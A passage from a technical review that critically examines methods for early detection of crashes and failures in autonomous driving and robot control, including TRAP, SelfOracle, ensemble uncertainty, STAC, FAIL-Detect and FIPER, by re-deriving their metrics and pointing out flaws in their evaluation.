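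A more practical concern is that the formula adds up rewards over time, so a run can rank higher just by lasting longer. Suppose the network gives every state a reward of 0.1. A run of 100 steps then has a total of 10, and a noisy run that crashes after 40 steps has a total of 4. The formula puts the probability of the correct order at 99.8%, but the reward could not help anyone tell when danger begins, because it is the same for a clear road and for a car about to hit a wall.

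T-REX largely avoids this problem because it compares pieces of equal length. To check whether D-REX had learned more than a bonus for staying alive, Brown and colleagues trained another program with a reward of 1 for every time step. D-REX did better in every game except Pong. Bastola and colleagues don't describe comparing pieces of equal length or running a similar check.

### Cutting the crash runs

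Bastola and colleagues generate crash examples for TRAP in MetaDrive, a fast driving simulator, by varying traffic density and adding noise to the expert policy. The car observes its surroundings through 240 simulated lidar beams, 12 lane detectors and 12 detectors for the sides of the road. A run is labeled 1 if it ends in a worst-case state and 0 otherwise.

They then crop each run from the end to a random length. From every crash run they cut several further pieces, which all start at the first step and stop at different random points. Each piece keeps the label of the run it came from. If o, a and r stand for the recorded observations, actions and learned rewards, a piece that stops at step k is

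(o[:k], a[:k], r[:k], 1)

and the final training set contains both the runs and these extra pieces.

The classifier is DistilBERT, a compact language model. A small added network converts the observation, action and reward at each time step into a list of numbers like the one DistilBERT normally receives for each word, so a drive takes the place of a sentence. Fine-tuning then trains the model to predict the label. The reward adds no information, because it is computed from the observation, but it may still help by condensing 240 distances into one number related to driving quality.

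A hypothetical crash run of 100 steps illustrates what the inherited labels do. The deviation onset is at step 70, and the random cuts fall at steps 12, 37, 61 and 88. The example ignores the initial crop.

| Piece ends at step | What has happened by then | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Nothing unusual | Crash |
| 37 | Nothing unusual | Crash |
| 61 | Nothing unusual | Crash |
| 88 | The deviation has been under way for 18 steps | Crash |

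Three of the four pieces are labeled as crashes even though they end before anything has gone wrong. This is roughly the expected share, since 69% of the possible cuts fall before step 70. The initial crop makes the imbalance worse. If it can keep any portion of the run, from almost nothing to the whole, and the later cuts divide what remains, about 95% of the extra pieces end before the onset.

The share would be even higher on a real road, where trouble takes up a tiny part of most trips. In Tempe, the woman began to cross about six seconds before the impact. If a similar crash ended a ten-minute drive, 99% of evenly spaced cuts would come before the pedestrian stepped into the road.

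These labels are correct, because each run did end in a crash. With enough data, the classifier could still learn to give ordinary beginnings low scores, but only if the training set contains ordinary beginnings from safe runs in realistic numbers. However, TRAP adds pieces only from the crashes.

T-REX also trains on pieces with inherited labels. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that these labels are noisy, but found that the method coped well with a good deal of noise in the rankings. That result offers limited reassurance about TRAP because the errors are different. In T-REX, the better run of a pair may happen to supply the worse piece, and a different draw of pieces can correct the mistake. In TRAP, the extra pieces can be mislabeled in only one direction, with a crash label on uneventful driving, so drawing more of them does not correct the error.

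### What the training optimises

Bastola and colleagues describe the method as maximising the time to the consequence, which they say leads to early detection. The training procedure minimizes two quantities. One is the ranking loss for the reward, and the other is the classifier's *cross-entropy*, which for a piece with label l and predicted crash probability q is

loss = −[l log q + (1 − l) log(1 − q)]

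Neither contains the time left before the crash. In the example above, a prediction of 0.9 has the same loss at step 12 as at step 88. If the classifier cannot distinguish two beginnings, its best prediction for both is the share of such beginnings that have a crash label in the training set. It can therefore learn to warn early when there is early evidence, but the loss does not favor an early warning over a late one.

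Bastola and colleagues present four more formulas as processes that cutting the trajectories solves "implicitly". These formulas are better read as interpretations, and some do not match the accompanying explanation.

One of them adjusts the weights of the reward network to maximise the discounted reward along a piece plus a term for how far the behaviour departs from the expert's. But the ranking has already fixed those weights before the cutting begins. The term also has the wrong sign, since Bastola and colleagues call it a penalty and maximising the expression would encourage departures from the expert.

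Another is supposed to train the classifier to anticipate the worst case:

minimise over φ: E[ 1_crash · exp(−α Σ r̂(s)) ]

Here φ is the classifier's weights, α is a constant, and 1_crash is one for crash runs and zero for the rest. The expression to be minimized does not contain φ, so changing the classifier cannot alter it. The exponential gets smaller as the reward rises, which contradicts the explanation that the expression heavily penalizes the model when a high-reward run ends in a crash. Safe runs drop out of the expression.

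The formula that comes closest to a statement about earliness links the crash probability to the time remaining, T, and the time elapsed, t:

P(crash | prefix) ∝ exp(−β (T/t) Σ r̂(s))

A monitor could not compute this during a drive, because T is not yet known. If the rewards are positive, the probability also falls as the time remaining grows, so the score would be lowest when a warning would be most useful.

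The fourth formula is a weighted sum of cross-entropies over pieces of different lengths, and it resembles the actual training. However, its weights increase with length, so errors on late pieces count more than errors on early ones. The description of the cutting procedure includes no weights.

Cutting trajectories at random is still useful because it removes the impact from most examples, so the classifier has to use whatever came before. The benefit comes from the choice of training examples, and how early the resulting alarms are has to be measured.

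### Length as a clue

Only crash runs supply extra pieces, so the length of an example can indicate its label. Bastola and colleagues do not report the lengths in their training set, but a simple case shows how well length could predict the label. Suppose that half of the runs crash, that every run lasts 100 steps, and that the initial crop keeps anything from almost none of a run to all of it. Each crash run then yields four more pieces.

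| Length of example | Share with a crash label |
|---|---|
| Under 20 steps | 92% |
| Over 80 steps | 59% |
| All lengths | 83% |

In this case, a classifier could do better than chance by using the trajectory's length and no information about the road. DistilBERT has access to the length because it receives one input per time step, each with its position in the sequence. Length would probably be a stronger clue in real crash runs, because a crash ends the simulation early.

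Every drive begins as a short prefix, so a monitor that had learned to associate short prefixes with danger would give its highest scores in the first seconds of a trip and lower scores as the drive went on. Even without the length clue, the surplus of crash examples would raise the score of any prefix that contained no evidence either way.

It is unclear whether TRAP relied on run length as a clue. Its test runs were complete except for their final steps, and it flagged only about half of them, so it had not simply learned to call everything a crash. A classifier trained on length alone would show how much of TRAP's performance this clue can explain. Cutting the safe runs in the same way as the crash runs would remove most of the clue. Oh and Iyengar took a similar precaution with their taxi trips six years earlier.

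### Noise as a clue

The crashes come partly from noise that Bastola and colleagues added to the simulated driver, and a driver with noisy controls is more likely to crash. If that noise is present from the first step, even a 12-step piece can contain real warning signs, such as jittery steering or uneven acceleration. The crash label on that piece would then be more informative than the worked example suggests.

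A monitor that recognises injected noise may not recognise other kinds of danger. The Uber car in Tempe, for example, crashed because its software kept losing track of a pedestrian, not because its controls were jittery. TRAP gets information about the noise both from the actions, which its classifier receives directly, and from the learned reward, which comes from a ranking that defines less noise as better.

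Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found that a learned reward function can rely on features that merely accompany good behaviour. Irrelevant features, errors in the stated preferences and incomplete information all made the problem worse. TRAP plausibly has all three, since jitter accompanies the low-ranked runs, a noisy run may turn out well by luck, and lidar beams show only part of the traffic. The worst failures that Tien and colleagues describe occur when a program maximises the mistaken reward. TRAP does not do that, but it still passes the reward to its classifier.

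The published test would not reveal such a shortcut. Bastola and colleagues say the training and test runs differ mainly in their random seeds, so the same sources of noise probably appear in both. A more informative test would use crashes caused by heavy traffic alone, or by a fault that leaves the driving smooth until the last moment, such as a failure to detect an obstacle.

### Results on 14,000 simulated drives

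Bastola and colleagues trained TRAP on 5,000 expert trajectories and tested it on more than 14,000 others. They do not say how many final steps they trimmed from each test trajectory.

The test's labels come from the hand-written rules for odd driving described earlier, not from crashes. A recall of 0.902 therefore means that TRAP flagged 90.2% of the trajectories that at least one rule labelled as odd, not that it warned of 90% of the crashes. The test is still useful for measuring whether a detector trained on crashes also learns to detect bad driving. However, a safe drive with one sharp turn counts as a positive, and a crash that follows smooth driving may count as a negative.

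The table shows TRAP and five of the seven methods that Bastola and colleagues compared it with. The last column is derived from the other figures and does not appear in their paper.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Normal trajectories flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAP | 0.754 | 0.902 | 0.822 | 23% |
| Isolation Forest | 0.949 | 0.539 | 0.688 | 2% |
| Recurrent network (LSTM) | 0.925 | 0.508 | 0.656 | 3% |
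| One-class SVM | 0.503 | 0.777 | 0.611 | 60% |
| Local Outlier Factor | 0.724 | 0.379 | 0.498 | 11% |
| Oh and Iyengar's method | 0.318 | 0.579 | 0.411 | 97% |

Like TRAP, the recurrent network learned from crash labels. Isolation Forest, the one-class SVM and Local Outlier Factor look for unusual data without labels. Isolation Forest, for example, splits the data at random and treats a case as unusual if only a few splits separate it from the rest.

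TRAP's precision of 0.754, its recall and its accuracy of 82.8% imply that it flagged about 23% of normal trajectories. These three figures fit together only if about 44% of the test trajectories were anomalous, or 440 out of every 1,000. TRAP flagged about 397 of those 440, and at its precision it must also have flagged about 130 of the 560 normal ones. A detector that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of anomalies, so with 44% anomalies its F1 score would be 0.611. Bastola and colleagues report exactly this score for the one-class SVM in several tests where its alarms had no correlation with the labels, which confirms the 44%.

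False alarms on nearly one in four normal trajectories would be far too many for a car in daily use, where serious trouble is much rarer than 44%. Raising the cut-off would reduce them, but it would also lower TRAP's high recall. Bastola and colleagues emphasise that TRAP's recall was 39 percentage points higher than that of the recurrent network, the best method trained on the same labels. But the network flagged only 3% of normal trajectories, and a lower cut-off would have raised its recall. The AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous trajectory gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, is a fairer comparison because it does not depend on a cut-off. It was 0.90 for TRAP and 0.77 for the recurrent network.

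That is a substantial gap, but its cause is uncertain. TRAP differs from the recurrent network in its learned reward and its pretrained language model, and perhaps also in its cut trajectories. Bastola and colleagues do not report results with any of these parts removed, so the reward, which takes up much of the method, could account for much of the gap or almost none of it.

The comparison with Oh and Iyengar's method is even less informative. The method flagged 97% of the normal trajectories but only 58% of the anomalous ones, so reversing all its answers would have raised its accuracy from 27% to 73%. Bastola and colleagues had to rebuild the method themselves, and they searched for the cut-off with the best F1 score. Flagging everything would have scored 0.611, well above the reported 0.411, so the search must have missed that option or used different data. The poor result seems at least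 as likely to come from a fault in the reconstruction as from a failure of the original idea.

### Where Isolation Forest kept up

Isolation Forest matched or beat TRAP in several tests, although it needs no crash labels, reward function or language model. In one set of experiments, Bastola and colleagues left some kinds of anomaly out of the training data and measured F1 on the test trajectories.

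| Left out of training | TRAP | Isolation Forest |
|---|---|---|
| Two most common kinds | 0.869 | 0.889 |
| Three most common kinds | 0.871 | 0.849 |
| Three rarest kinds | 0.820 | 0.801 |
| Two rarest kinds | 0.732 | 0.692 |

Isolation Forest scored 0.688 with all kinds of anomaly in its training data. Leaving out the two most common kinds raised its score by 20 points, presumably because the method learns what is normal from its training data, and sharp braking no longer looked normal. Much of TRAP's lead in the main test may therefore come from the many anomalies in Isolation Forest's training data. With cleaner data, the simpler method would be competitive.

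Another set of experiments disturbed the lidar readings to imitate rain, fog, faulty beams and other problems, with eight kinds of disturbance at three intensities each. Isolation Forest had a higher F1 score than TRAP in three of the 24 combinations and tied in one. Bastola and colleagues also report the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely alarms and labels agree and is zero for a detector that flags everything. Isolation Forest had the higher coefficient in ten combinations, but it was inconsistent, falling to 0.10 under heavy fog-like noise and 0.04 under a heavy mixture of disturbances. TRAP's F1 score stayed between 0.80 and 0.88 throughout, which is the best evidence in the paper for choosing the more complicated method.

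TRAP often performed better as its sensor data got worse. Heavy dropout, which sets many lidar readings to zero, raised its F1 score from 0.822 to 0.877. Bastola and colleagues suggest that noise can increase the contrast between normal and abnormal driving. A simpler explanation is that the disturbance lowered the scores TRAP gave trajectories overall, which had the same effect as a stricter cut-off. The reported figures imply that heavy dropout reduced recall from 90% to about 87% and the false alarm rate from 23% to about 9% of normal trajectories. Raising the threshold on a detector with an AUC of 0.90 would produce roughly this trade-off. If this explanation is right, the original cut-off was a poor choice for F1, and TRAP still depends on the kind of tuning that its designers criticise in earlier methods.

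### The missing lead times

Bastola and colleagues present early detection as the purpose of TRAP, but they report no lead times. The classifier labels each test trajectory once, after receiving all of it except the trimmed end. The results do not show at which step the score first crossed the cut-off, or how long before a crash it did so. A detector that needed nearly the whole drive to classify it correctly could have produced the same precision, recall and AUC as one that needed only the first half.

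The measurement would not be difficult, because the simulator records the step at which each crash occurs and the classifier can score every prefix of a run. Bastola and colleagues promised to release their code, which would let others make the measurement, but no later version of the paper or follow-up study appears to report the result.

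## Learning only from normal operation, in cars and robots

TRAP learns from recorded crashes. A monitor doesn't need crash recordings if it can learn what normal operation looks like and warn when the machine's behavior increasingly departs from it. Recordings of normal operation are easy to collect, and engineers don't have to guess how the machine might fail.

The approach assumes that unfamiliar situations are dangerous and familiar ones are safe, but either assumption can be wrong. The first snow of winter looks unfamiliar to a monitor trained on summer images, so it raises false alarms even though most cars get home safely. A commuter who tailgates on the same motorway every morning produces ordinary images, so the monitor gives no warning before the day the car in front brakes hard.

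### How SelfOracle sets its threshold

For driving, the historical starting point is SelfOracle, the tool that Stocco, Calzana and colleagues built around their image-reconstructing network. Such a network, an *autoencoder*, squeezes each camera image into a short list of numbers and then redraws the image from that list. The list is too short to hold every detail, so the network has to rely on regularities in its training images, in this case laps of three simulated tracks in sunshine. It redraws other scenes less accurately. The risk score is the average squared difference between the image x and its copy x′:

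d(x, x′) = (1/WHC) Σ (x − x′)²

The sum runs over every pixel and colour channel, W and H are the image's width and height, and C is the number of channels.

A single odd frame can raise this error for a tenth of a second without affecting the drive, so SelfOracle averages the error over the last few frames before comparing it with the threshold.

To set the threshold, Stocco and colleagues collect the errors from normal driving and fit a Gamma distribution to them. This is a single-humped curve that starts at zero and has a long tail on the right. It suits a sum of squared pixel errors, which can never be negative. Engineers choose a tolerable false alarm rate ε and place the threshold θ so that a share ε of the curve lies above it:

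θ = F⁻¹(1 − ε)

where F is the cumulative distribution, the share of the curve below a given error. In one worked example, the fitted curve has a shape parameter of 15 and a rate parameter of 392. Its mean is 15/392, or 0.038, and 1% of it lies above 0.065. The alarm therefore sounds when the smoothed error reaches about 1.7 times its normal average. Accepting a 5% tail would lower the threshold to 0.056.

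Because the procedure uses no crash data, it gives no control over recall. The curve describes only normal driving, so engineers cannot tell from it how many crashes would push the error above 0.065.

### What the 77% refers to

Stocco and colleagues tested SelfOracle on three neural networks that had learned to steer by copying a human driver. Each network drove two laps of each track, at up to 30 mph, in sunshine and in seven altered conditions, which combined changing daylight with rain, snow or fog. The weather and light grew stronger and weaker in 60-second cycles. The simulator recorded every collision and every departure from the road.

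In this test, an alarm counts as a hit only if it falls in the 30-frame window ending 50 frames before the crash. At 10 to 12 frames per second, the alarm has to come at least four seconds and at most about eight seconds before the crash. By the stopping formula used earlier, a car at 30 mph with a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs about 2.5 seconds of warning, so a hit would leave time to stop.

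These are the results for the variational autoencoder, which had the highest recall at the 5% setting:

| Setting | Recall | False alarms in sunshine | False alarms in altered conditions | Precision in altered conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% (405 of 526) | 4.6% of windows | 11.9% of windows | 28% |
| 1% | 56% (294 of 526) | 0.2% of windows | 5.2% of windows | 32% |

The paper's introduction pairs the 77% recall with a 1% false alarm rate, but no row of the results has that combination. The 77% recall comes with false alarms on 4.6% of windows in sunshine. Since a window lasts about three seconds, that is roughly one false alarm per minute of ordinary driving. The stricter setting reduces this to about one every 25 minutes, which is still far too many for a monitor that brakes the car, and it misses 44% of the crashes.

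In altered conditions, the false alarm rate at the 5% setting was more than twice as high as in sunshine. Stocco and colleagues expected this, because the weather looked different from the training images even where the car coped with it. The assumption that safe driving looks like the training data therefore fails in these conditions.

The choice of network affected the threshold more than how well the score ranked dangerous windows above safe ones. A recurrent network that predicts the next frame from earlier ones had an AUC of 0.915, almost the same as the variational autoencoder's 0.924. At the 5% setting, however, the recurrent network caught only 10% of the crashes and raised no false alarms in sunshine, because its threshold was far too high. A lower threshold would have caught many of the crashes it missed.

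Stocco and colleagues also claim warnings up to six seconds ahead. Performance hardly fell when they moved the window further from the crash, which surprised them because prediction should get harder with distance. They caution that the tracks may explain this, since the anomalies were designed to grow steadily. The images were already abnormal long before the car left the road. In such a test, a heavy-rain detector could do about as well as a crash predictor, and the six-second result is little evidence of how early the method could warn of a hazard that appears suddenly.

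### When the driving software is at fault

SelfOracle receives the camera image but no data from the driving software, so two cars with the same view get the same score even if one has a faulty steering network. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) examines this weakness using 265 failures in the same simulator. Some came from severe weather or darkness, some from milder weather, and a third group from a faulty steering network in the familiar sunshine.

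SelfOracle caught 95% of the failures in severe conditions, averaged over one, two and three seconds before the failure. With faulty steering networks, it caught 57% on average, and that share fell quickly as the time before the failure increased.

| Time before failure | SelfOracle's recall, faulty networks | Recall of a 50-network ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 82% | 100% |
| 2 seconds | 49% | 97% |
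| 3 seconds | 41% | 81% |

An *ensemble* is a group of steering networks trained on the same images from different random starting points. The networks produce similar steering angles on familiar stretches of road but differ more on unfamiliar ones, so the variance of the angles serves as the risk score. Across all three groups of failures, the 50-network ensemble had a recall of 94% and a precision of 96%, compared with 79% and 60% for SelfOracle. An ensemble of five networks had the same 94% recall with a precision of 78%, and took 2.5 milliseconds per image, a fifth of SelfOracle's time.

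All these figures are somewhat optimistic, because Grewal and colleagues report each method at the threshold that worked best in the evaluation. They also tried many more configurations of the ensembles than of the older methods.

Grewal and colleagues also trained the ensembles separately from the software that failed, kept only networks that could drive several clean laps, and computed the scores on images from existing recordings. When a faulty network steered towards the edge of the road, the healthy networks probably gave different outputs because the view from there was unusual. SelfOracle received the same view, but its error crossed the threshold less often, probably because it weights every pixel equally, including those in the sky, while the ensemble's score changes only when a difference in the image matters for steering.

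Later comparisons with SelfOracle need care because its results depend on the setting used. *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports that a method built on the image generator Stable Diffusion caught 69–72% of the failures, with false alarms in 15–18% of normal windows. It reports that SelfOracle caught 55% with the same steering network, but that figure comes from SelfOracle's strict 1% setting, which gave false alarms in 6% of normal windows. At the 5% setting, SelfOracle had already caught 76% with false alarms in 13%, which is better than the new method on both measures.

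The new method's best variant reached 66% precision, against SelfOracle's 37%, but it was tested on only 480 normal windows, while SelfOracle was tested on 3,142. If the new method kept its false alarm rate on 3,142 normal windows, its precision would fall to about 23%.

SelfOracle's measure of unfamiliarity has also been used to choose which moments of a simulated drive to test more thoroughly. Judging by the figures in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), its choices led to about twice as many failures as random choices for one driving system, but only 13% more for another. The paper's own method, Foresee, ranks moments by risk and had a failure rate 38% higher than SelfOracle's across the two systems.

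*EvoEye* (2026) moves further from learning only from normal operation. Its monitor predicts safety failures from signals inside several modules of the driving software, then improves by searching a simulator for scenarios where its predictions are wrong. The search requires running the complete driving system repeatedly, which learning from normal operation was meant to avoid.

### Novelty inside a driving network

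A driving network's internal features might be a better basis for measuring unfamiliarity than raw pixels, because the network computes them in order to drive. Advani, Hogale and Kumar tested this in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (September 2026), using VAD, a network that plans a car's path from camera images. They fitted a statistical model to VAD's features on training data and scored each new moment by how improbable its features were.

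The test covered 5,119 moments in recorded drives. A plan counted as a failure if it strayed more than two metres on average from the human driver's path over the next three seconds, or would have led to a collision that the human avoided. About 31% of the plans failed.

| Information used by the monitor | Learned from failures | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty of the camera-image features | No | 0.500 |
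| Novelty of the bird's-eye-view features | No | 0.526 |
| Planner's internal features | Yes | 0.844 |
| Car's motion, driving command and planned path | Yes | 0.900 |
| Both of the last two | Yes | 0.890 |

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, so image novelty did not help rank the bad plans above the good ones. The planner's internal features did contain useful information, but extracting it required examples of failure. Even with those examples, a monitor without access to the network's internals did better.

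Novelty was more useful for LaneSegNet, a network that maps lanes. The novelty scores had AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73 for failures, defined as cases where the matched lanes were on average more than half a metre out of place. This may be because unusual road layouts are harder to map, whereas a strange-looking street does not necessarily require a difficult manoeuvre.

The result of 0.500 does not show that every novelty score would fail. Advani and colleagues averaged each of VAD's image features over the whole picture, so a distant pedestrian would hardly have changed the average. For LaneSegNet, keeping the cameras separate and focusing on the lower half of the image, where most of the road is, raised the AUC from 0.64 to 0.68. The drives were recorded, and the car never followed VAD's plan, so the failures are disagreements with a human driver and calculated collisions, not crashes.

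The audit also shows how a high AUC can be misleading. One definition counted a plan as a failure if its direction of travel differed from the human driver's by more than 10 degrees. Trained monitors scored between 0.91 and 0.93 on this definition, but a monitor that received only the driving command still scored 0.795, because such disagreements are common in turns and rare on straight roads. On strongly curved paths, where most of the failures occurred, every monitor performed close to chance.

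For example, suppose that 5% of 1,000 plans for straight roads fail, and half of 200 plans for turns fail. A score that is high for every turn and low for every straight road would have an AUC of 0.79, even though it can't predict which turns will fail. SelfOracle's six-second result may have a similar explanation, with bad weather in place of turns.

### Surprise at how other vehicles move

Other researchers measure surprise from vehicle movements instead of images. In *Learning Representation for Anomaly Detection of Vehicle Trajectories*, Jiao, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained an autoencoder on the paths of surrounding vehicles and the road map. The autoencoder compresses each situation into ten numbers, four of which have fixed meanings. Three describe whether the vehicle is going straight, left or right, and one describes how closely it follows the vehicle ahead. The anomalies in their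 tests were paths they had altered slightly to mislead a car's prediction software, so the tests concern tampering more than crashes.

Ordinary traffic was the subject in January 2026, when Lyu, Fu and Bayen (2026), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction via Transformer-Based Models*, cut recordings of a 640-metre stretch of US freeway into 28,982 five-second scenes. Each scene contains one central car and up to six neighbours. A network receives the first 2.5 seconds and predicts how every vehicle will move in the rest. The error for vehicle a at time t is

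e = position error + 0.5 × speed error

and in the version the researchers chose, the scene's score is the largest error of any vehicle at any moment. Isolation Forest, the outlier detector that Bastola and colleagues compared with TRAP, then separates unusual scores from ordinary ones.

The recordings have no crash labels, so Lyu and colleagues checked their scores against five conventional measures of danger. The strongest rank correlation, 0.31, was with a measure of how harshly vehicles closed in on one another. The correlation with the shortest time-to-collision was −0.24, negative as expected. Both correlations are weak, though Lyu and colleagues call them moderate. They argue that perfect agreement would not be a good sign, because the conventional measures compare vehicles only in pairs.

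The method flagged 2,832 scenes, of which 388 were not flagged by either a time-to-collision threshold of 1.5 seconds or an Isolation Forest trained on physical measurements. In one of the 388, a car drifts sideways and the car behind brakes abruptly, though time-to-collision never falls below the threshold. This looks like a real hazard, but it is a single example. Without outcomes for the other scenes, the 388 could include many that were unusual but harmless.

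Another drawback of prediction error for early warning is that it can't be computed until the predicted moment has arrived. In the example of the drifting car, the hard braking contributes to the score only once the driver is braking. Lyu and colleagues analyse complete scenes offline and report no lead times. A monitor in a car would have to use forecasts over much shorter periods, which would leave more time to react but less time for the prediction error to grow.

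### Inconsistent plans in robot control

Another signal comes from robots that learn tasks from human demonstrations. Many of them plan a short sequence of movements, carry out the first part and then plan again. If a robot plans 16 steps and executes eight, the second half of the old plan covers the same moments as the first half of the new one. If these two halves differ greatly, the robot is behaving erratically.

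Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, turned this into a detector called STAC. Comparing two single plans would not work, because a robot may reasonably pass an obstacle on either side, and its control software picks one at random. STAC therefore draws many plans at each planning step and measures the distance D between the old and new distributions over the shared moments. The risk score is the sum of these distances since the start of the run:

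η_t = D₁ + D₂ + … + D_j

A policy that keeps switching between left and right builds up a high score, and so does one that is slightly jittery throughout.

Agia and colleagues set the limit by running the robot on familiar versions of the task and taking the score that 95% of the successful runs stayed below. They used 50 runs for each simulated task and ten for a real one. The limit keeps false alarms to about 5% of successful runs that resemble those.

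In one simulated task, two robots had to close a box. They succeeded in 41% of runs with boxes of unfamiliar size and shape, so unfamiliarity did not always lead to failure in this test.

| Detector | Failures caught | Successful runs flagged | Mean detection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | 99% | 7% | 14.7 s |
| Novelty of the robot's own image features | 100% | 100% | 1.6 s |
| Novelty of features from CLIP, a general image model | 100% | 100% | 8.2 s |
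| GPT-4o watching video | 69% | 5% | 21.0 s |
| STAC and GPT-4o together | 100% | 10% | 14.3 s |

The novelty detectors flagged every run with an unfamiliar box, including all the successful ones, so the fastest detector in the table is useless as a warning. In another simulated task, pushing a T-shaped block, novelty was correlated with failure and a similar detector performed well. Whether unfamiliarity signals danger depends on how well the robot handles new situations, which a monitor trained only on normal operation cannot learn.

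STAC has the opposite weakness. When a robot confidently puts an object in the wrong place, its plans stay consistent, and STAC caught only 44% of these failures. Adding a vision-language model, an AI system that answers questions about video, raised the share to 93% but also increased the false alarm rate by 7%. GPT-4o, one such model, took an average of 14 seconds to answer, which is tolerable when a robot is only failing to make progress.

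On a real robot that pushed a chair, STAC alone caught eight of ten failures after 9.8 seconds on average and wrongly flagged one of ten successful runs. With GPT-4o added, it caught all ten failures after 9.6 seconds on average, again with one false alarm. Each rate is based on only ten runs, so a single run changes it by ten percentage points.

These detection times count from the start of the run, so they are not lead times. Agia and colleagues state that their approach detects failures as they occur and is not meant to predict them. A later thesis that includes the work, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), repeats this limitation.

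### Faster alarms and stricter timing

STAC's fixed limit tends to delay early alarms. The limit reflects the total score for a complete successful run, so a robot that turns erratic near the start must still build up about a full run's score before the alarm triggers. Suppose a normal run adds 1 to the score at each of 20 steps and the limit is 22. If a robot's plans become three times as inconsistent after step 5, its score passes 22 at step 11. A limit set 10% above the normal running total at each step would trigger the alarm at step 6.

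Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, used alarm limits that change during the run. Their detector, FAIL-Detect, sets a band around the average score at each moment of successful runs, based on the usual spread, and raises an alarm when a new run's score leaves the band. Their best score comes from a network trained to transform observations from successful runs into random noise with an approximately bell-shaped distribution. The score is the squared distance of a transformed observation from the centre of that distribution, which is large for unfamiliar observations. Xu and colleagues report that the detector was more accurate and faster than STAC.

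Their real-world tests also show that unfamiliar scenes don't always lead to failure. A robot that had practised wiping up spills with white and grey towels received a green one. Another had to fold a crumpled towel with a spatula lying beside it. The robots usually failed to fold the towel but sometimes succeeded, so a detector that reacted only to the unfamiliar scene would have raised some false alarms.

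In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) present FIPER, a system that raises an alarm only if the robot's observations have been unfamiliar for a while and its planned actions have also been uncertain. To detect unfamiliar observations, they train a network on observations from successful runs to imitate another network with fixed random weights. The imitation is good on familiar observations and poor on new ones. To measure uncertainty, they sample many plans and compute their *entropy*, which is low when the plans fall into a few clear groups and high when they scatter.

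Entropy is a better choice than variance here because a robot's plans can vary widely even when it is operating normally, as when they fall into two distinct groups, one for grasping a cup from the left and one for grasping it from the right. Römer and colleagues report that FIPER detected failures more accurately and earlier than existing methods in five simulated and real environments.

Because the rule requires both signals, the alarm has to wait for the slower one, and it may never sound if a robot acts confidently but wrongly in a strange scene. Agia and colleagues added the vision-language model to catch this kind of failure.

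Such detectors are hard to compare by speed. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) divides the time of the first alarm by the length of the task's longest run, so 0 means an instant alarm and 1 means an alarm at the end of that run. It then averages the results over only the failures that the detector caught. As the paper warns, a detector can therefore achieve a low detection time by flagging very few runs, or by flagging every run immediately, as the novelty detectors in the box-closing test nearly did.

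Two studies from the second half of 2026 measure time from when the failure begins. For *FailureSpot* (2026), annotators marked when each robot began to fail and, if it still finished the task, when it recovered. The detector scores every time step, so researchers can check whether the score is low before the failure and high during it.

*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) averages the failure onset times marked by three annotators. It sets the detector's alarm threshold at the highest score reached in any of 19 successful runs, and evaluates the detector on 320 failed runs and 80 successful ones. It reports alarms before the onset separately and leaves them out of the detection rate. This prevents lucky false alarms from raising the rate, but it also excludes correct early warnings, such as one given a second before the onset.

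### Why robots are the easier case

A robot arm often repeats one task, so step 40 of today's run can be compared with step 40 of yesterday's, and the threshold can change over the course of the run. Car trips don't line up this way. Forty seconds in, a car may be at a traffic light or on a motorway, so SelfOracle had to use a single threshold for everything.

Robots also tend to fail more slowly than cars. Fifteen seconds may be quick enough to notice that a box is not closing, but in Tempe about six seconds passed between the woman's first step into the road and the impact. Some robot failures are urgent too, such as an arm about to knock something over, and the detection times in the box-closing test could be too long for these.

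A robot can often stop where it is, so a false alarm does little more than pause its work, while a needless stop on a motorway creates a new danger. A robot can also adjust its movements instead of stopping. *EVE* (Ali, Patlin and colleagues, 2025) uses STAC's score to trigger vision-language models that suggest a correction, which the system blends into the robot's next movements. Over four simulated tasks with one type of robot arm, the average success rate rose from 72.2% to 76.2%. A false alarm in this system uses some computing time and adjusts a movement that may already have been right.

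## Predicting a collision within the next few seconds

Unfamiliar scenes are often harmless, as the monitors trained on normal operation showed. With enough recorded crashes, engineers can instead train a monitor to estimate the probability that this car will crash within the next few seconds. Training compares each score with a label derived from the time of the crash. If the crash happens at time y and the prediction window is H seconds long, the usual label for time t is

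label = 1 if 0 < y − t ≤ H, otherwise 0

Danger has no exact start, so researchers have used three training targets, each of which treats the frames before the crash differently. The table shows all three targets for three frames from the same crash video.

| Time before crash | All frames positive, with weights | Fixed window of 1.5 s | Time of occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 s | Crash, weight 0.02 | Safe | No crash in the next 2 s |
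| 1.2 s | Crash, weight 0.30 | Crash | Crash in the 12th tenth of a second |
| 0.3 s | Crash, weight 0.74 | Crash | Crash in the 3rd tenth of a second |

### Every frame counts, but not equally

Chan and colleagues labelled every frame of an accident video as positive in 2016 and gave frames exponentially less weight the further they were from the crash. With time in seconds, such a loss for a crash video is

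loss = −Σ e^−(y − t) log s_t

where s_t is the risk score at time t. Frames from safe videos all have full weight, and their loss is −Σ log(1 − s_t).

Suppose the monitor gives all three frames in the table a score of 0.2. Each frame would add 1.61 to the unweighted loss. Weighting reduces this to 1.19 for the frame at 0.3 seconds, 0.48 for the one at 1.2 seconds, and 0.03 for the one at 4 seconds. The small penalty for missing the danger four seconds ahead is reasonable if nothing dangerous is visible yet.

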